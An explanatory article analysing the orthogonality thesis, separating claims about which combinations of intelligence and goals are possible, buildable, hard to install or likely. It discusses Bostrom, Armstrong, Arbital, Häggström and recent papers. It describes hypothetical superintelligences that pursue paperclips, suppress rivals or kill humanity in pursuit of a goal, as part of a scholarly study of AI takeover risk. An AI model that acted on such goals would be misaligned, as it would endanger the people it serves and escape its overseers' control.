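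| Buildability | People who can build an AI at all could build one with almost any goal | A large class of goals that no method within human reach could produce | Armstrong's draft, and in a weaker form his paper |
| Difficulty | Giving an intelligent agent one goal is no harder than giving it another | A goal that takes much more work to install than another | Nowhere; Bostrom rejects it |
| Likelihood | Knowing how intelligent an actual agent is tells us nothing about which goals it probably has | A tendency for certain goals to go with high intelligence in actual agents | Armstrong's draft, which expects it to collapse as people learn how AIs will work |

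Some phrases from the period, such as Armstrong's "essentially unrelated" and the "independent variables" in Bostrom's 2014 book, also suggest the claim about what is likely, but the arguments around them are about what is possible.

The difficulty claim implies the buildability claim, which implies the possibility claim. If no goal is harder to install than any other, people who can build an AI with one goal can build one with another, and whatever people can build can exist.

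The claim about likelihood is separate, because something can be easy to make and still be rare. A painter can spray a hearse pink as easily as black, but someone who knows that a car is a hearse can be fairly sure it is black.

### Possible, but not easy

Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis implies that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is "logically possible". It does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, would be "practically easy", even for people who knew how to make it intelligent. Someone could therefore accept his thesis and still believe that nobody will ever build a superintelligence that is kind or one that only wants to make paperclips.

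Earlier in the article, he goes further and rejects the difficulty claim, saying that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand or calculating pi, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He gives no reason, but a plausible one is that a programmer can write a rule for calculating pi in a few lines, while nobody has written down everything people care about.

Whether simple goals are easier to give an AI than human values, as Bostrom claims, depends on how people build the AI. A copy of a human brain would have human values without anyone having to describe them, and engineers would have to work much harder to make it care only about pi. Simple goals can also be hard to install if they concern the outside world. For example, it is hard to give AIXI a goal about real paperclips.

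Bostrom's remark is consistent with the likelihood claim. If simple goals are easier to install, careless builders will probably install them more often. But this could be equally true of stupid and clever machines, so knowing how intelligent a machine is might still not help us predict its goals.

In his 2013 paper, Armstrong warns AI designers that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. He adds that they may fail to install the goals they chose, or may succeed and only then realise that they wanted something else, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

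His warning is modest, but it requires a little more than the claim that highly intelligent agents with bad goals are possible. It also requires that humans could build some of them, since otherwise designers would have nothing to worry about.

Armstrong also writes in the abstract that knowing an AI is highly intelligent "does not allow us to presume that it will be moral". This follows from his arguments if a presumption has to hold without exception, but people presume many things that have exceptions. If nearly all highly intelligent machines were moral, it would be reasonable to presume that the next one was too, at least when little was at stake. To rule out that presumption, Armstrong would have to show how common immoral machines are likely to be, and he doesn't try to.

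### A hundred designs

The numbers in this example are only an illustration and do not describe real machines. Suppose that people could build 100 different designs:

| | Benevolent | Not benevolent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low intelligence | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| High intelligence | 49 | 1 | 50 |

Every pairing in the table occurs, so the possibility and buildability claims both hold here, but the likelihood claim is false. A design picked at random has a 74% chance of being benevolent. That chance is 50% for a design with low intelligence and 98% for one with high intelligence.

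If we swap the 49 and the 1, only 2% of the highly intelligent designs are benevolent, but the possibility claim is still true. We therefore can't infer from it whether we are in the first situation, the second, or one in between.

The possibility claim can refute the argument that a machine must be benevolent because it is highly intelligent, since a single exception shows that the conclusion does not follow. Someone who argues only that the machine is *probably* benevolent has not made the same mistake, and in the original table they would be right 49 times out of 50.

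Even a 2% chance that a machine is not benevolent can be alarming. If people built 35 machines, each from a highly intelligent design picked at random, the chance that at least one would not be benevolent would be 1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 51%. However, this calculation assumes the 2% figure, which does not follow from the possibility claim.

The share of machines that are benevolent may also differ from the share of designs that are, because designers don't pick designs at random. A company might make a million copies of one benevolent design, while an army looking for a weapon might choose the only design that isn't benevolent. For the same reason, we can't infer that most AIs will have bad goals from the premise that most possible goals are bad. Most books make sense even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish.

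### Arbital's weak and strong forms

Arbital distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that, since making paperclips is a manageable task, an agent with that goal is possible. The strong form adds that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient" and faces no difficulties beyond those of making paperclips.

Arbital explains the strong form with an example in which aliens pay a superintelligence for every paperclip it makes. The superintelligence makes them only for the payment. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them. The strong form would be false if such an agent needed a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the blind spot made it less intelligent.

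The strong form concerns how well an agent with a given goal can think. It is easy to confuse with the difficulty claim, which concerns how hard it is for people to build such an agent. A goal could make an agent harder to build without making it think any worse. Arbital notes that some goals may be much harder to build and test than others.

In the comments on the Arbital article, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, discussed how efficient a paperclip maker has to be for the thesis to count as true. Yudkowsky, who had put his confidence in the thesis at 99%, suggested that it would be enough if a paperclip maker could be 95% as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with the same resources, and about equally advanced in its technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap would have to shrink towards zero as agents became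 more sophisticated. He thought 99% was far too confident even if 50% efficiency was enough, though by the 50% standard he would at least call the thesis very likely.

The difference between their standards could matter in a long competition. Suppose a paperclip maker's resources grow 95% as fast as a rival's because it thinks 95% as efficiently. If the two start with equal resources, then by the time the rival's have doubled 100 times, the paperclip maker's have doubled 95 times, and it has 1/32 as much as the rival.

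Arbital also considers whether the arguments for the thesis prove too much because they would work equally well for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. One argument appeals to the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> descriptions, and so that many chances for some mind to want paperclips. But there are just as many chances for some mind to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and we would expect that mind to be weak or defective. Arbital concedes that a sceptic would see this argument as supporting at most an "ultraweak" version of the thesis.

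Other arguments do better on this test because they give a good reason to treat goals differently from beliefs about arithmetic. An agent that wants paperclips and knows which research will lead to more of them can do that research as well as an agent that wants to help people, but an agent that gets its sums wrong will build bridges that fall down. These arguments still assume that an agent can learn the facts equally well whatever it wants, which critics of the thesis often deny.

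The case for working on AI safety needs the premise that the methods available to people can produce both AIs with the right values and AIs without them. Arbital's notes call this "implementation dependence". It is a claim about whether people can build AIs with two broad kinds of goals. It doesn't require that they can build AIs with nearly every goal, so it could be true even if nobody could ever build a machine that wanted to count sand.

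### From the thesis to a risk

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual argument that AI might cause human extinction:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first and instrumental intelligence in the second, so the conclusion does not follow. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who finds good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

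Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, because he can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. The example of the general supports his reply, since she gives up the battle only because she still wants to win the war. Müller and Cannon would need a case in which her intelligence alone leads her to decide that the war is not worth winning.

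Müller and Cannon also sometimes treat the thesis as a claim about likelihood. They say it is incompatible with the view that a superintelligence would be more likely than other intelligent beings to conclude that human extinction is ethically best. But a claim about what is possible is compatible with any such tendency. Even a claim about likelihood would conflict with that view only if the superintelligence's ethical conclusion affected its goals.

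Even if both premises use "intelligence" in the same sense, the second cannot show that the risk is large, because it is only about which goals *can* go with intelligence. Häggström accepts that a risk is just a nonzero probability that something will go wrong. He is unsure whether moral truths would compel every sufficiently intelligent machine to act on them. That uncertainty makes a catastrophe less likely but not impossible, so the conclusion still holds.

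He adds that by "nonzero" he does not mean tiny, and puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. But he refers readers to a book for his reasons, and the orthogonality thesis itself gives no reason to prefer 10% to one in a million. A risk that is merely logically possible may not even be worth considering, since a gold ball a mile wide is logically possible too.

Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong. The thesis suggests that an AI revising its final goal could settle on almost any goal, while a morality that compels every intelligent agent would leave only one. In the middle position, the number of goals it could settle on might lie somewhere in between. Designers would then have to find out which of those goals are good for people and give the AI a starting goal close enough to one of them. This position goes beyond Bostrom's thesis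 because it concerns which goals last, but it may be more useful to a designer than either extreme.

### Would intelligence change the goal?

An essay posted in April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible, which it calls "logical orthogonality", but denies "empirical orthogonality", the claim that such goals would plausibly survive realistic training, self-modification and competition.

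The essay's main argument is that a goal like making paperclips takes effort to keep. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, and a machine whose understanding of physics keeps changing would have to keep working out what counts as one. It would also have to resist changes to its motives that would help it compete. A rival that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid this extra work and tend to win. The essay therefore predicts that the final goals of advanced machines will drift towards increasing their own intelligence.

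If this is right, it counts against Arbital's strong form, under which any special difficulty in keeping a goal is evidence against the thesis. How strongly it counts depends on how much extra effort keeping the goal takes. A machine that spent a thousandth of its effort on remembering what a paperclip is would easily meet Yudkowsky's 95% standard, though it might still lose a long enough competition.

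The essay does not measure this disadvantage. Its main evidence is an analogy with people, whose urge to explore the next valley has grown into mapping the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. This suggests that intelligence can broaden a goal, but human drives were never as precise as "make paperclips". One commenter gave ants as a counterexample, since they are enormously successful without being very intelligent. If small, simple agents can copy themselves using very few resources, they might outcompete a few brilliant ones.

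The essay calls it "the real crux" that one machine with a stupid goal might win early and end the competition by suppressing all its rivals. It answers that the winner would still have to think hard to stay in control. But a paperclip maker can think hard in order to make paperclips, so this answer does not show that its final goal would change.

The essay's view, unlike the possibility claim, could be tested on real machines. It would lose support if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets even after major changes in how they represent the world, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence.

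*the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* makes a similar shift from possible agents to the ones people would produce, but starts from moral realism. It argues that the relevant question is whether a machine designed by people and 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would work out that some things aren't worth doing, not whether we can imagine a clever paperclip maker. It also objects to Bostrom's suggestion that a strong enough desire could override moral beliefs, arguing that designers cannot directly program values into an AI. This is a reasonable objection to using his suggestion as a prediction, but it does not refute the suggestion itself, because an agent with such a desire might be possible even if nobody knew how to make one.

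The thesis could also fail without making people safer. According to the 2026 essay, a superintelligence that cares about intelligence may be quite indifferent to human survival. Christiano thought that goals involving human values were more likely to be out of reach than the goal of making paperclips. He gave some weight to the possibility that powerful AIs could stably pursue only certain goals, perhaps only ones about their own sensory input, because people could not adequately supervise training for anything else. He therefore regarded most plausible failures of the thesis as bad news.

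Even a machine that always did what was morally right might be dangerous. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's 2014 book that supposes the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that followed this morality would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. It would kill everyone, because human brains are a very inefficient way to produce pleasure.

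### Correlation in trained systems

Several recent papers describe the thesis in a way that allows intelligence and good behaviour to be correlated. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes it roughly as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no "intrinsic" relationship, so training a very capable system does not guarantee any particular goal. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls the two "logically independent" but grants that smarter systems are, on average, better at planning far ahead and considering the people affected. This trend is compatible with the possibility claim but is some evidence against the likelihood claim, at least if the better behaviour reflects better goals.

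Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, study whether people take an AI's intelligence as a sign that it is moral. They cite growing evidence that more capable AI models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, and say that the thesis is "fully compatible" with such a correlation.

Myers and Everett attribute the correlation largely to deliberate safety work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that score well. Developers also test models extensively by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They say a highly capable model does not show the same moral alignment if it hasn't had this training, or if someone has retrained it to remove the effects.

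They then go too far in saying that knowing how intelligent an AI is should give "no diagnostic information" about its goals. If the correlation they describe extends to goals, an AI's intelligence is evidence about its goals, whatever causes the correlation. In the table of 100 designs, knowing that a design is intelligent raises the chance that it is benevolent from 74% to 98%.

A narrower version of their point is correct. Suppose the 74 benevolent designs are exactly the ones that received careful safety training. Someone who doesn't know which designs received it can still use intelligence as a clue to benevolence, because developers gave the training to 49 of the 50 highly intelligent designs but only 25 of the others. Once that person knows whether a design received the training, its intelligence is no further evidence of whether it is benevolent.

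The evidence about current models is also limited as evidence about final goals, because a model can agree with people about which acts are wrong without being motivated to avoid them, as Bostrom's paperclip maker could in 2003. *Architectural Wisdom* similarly warns that a system trained on human deliberation may learn reasoning that looks wise but fails in unfamiliar situations, and that people can expose this by deliberately trying to make it fail.

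If Myers and Everett are right about the cause, the correlation could weaken quickly. Competition might lead companies to spend less on safety, or developers might release capable, publicly downloadable models that have had no safety training. People who trust a model because it is clever would then have no warning that cleverness was no longer a reason to trust it.
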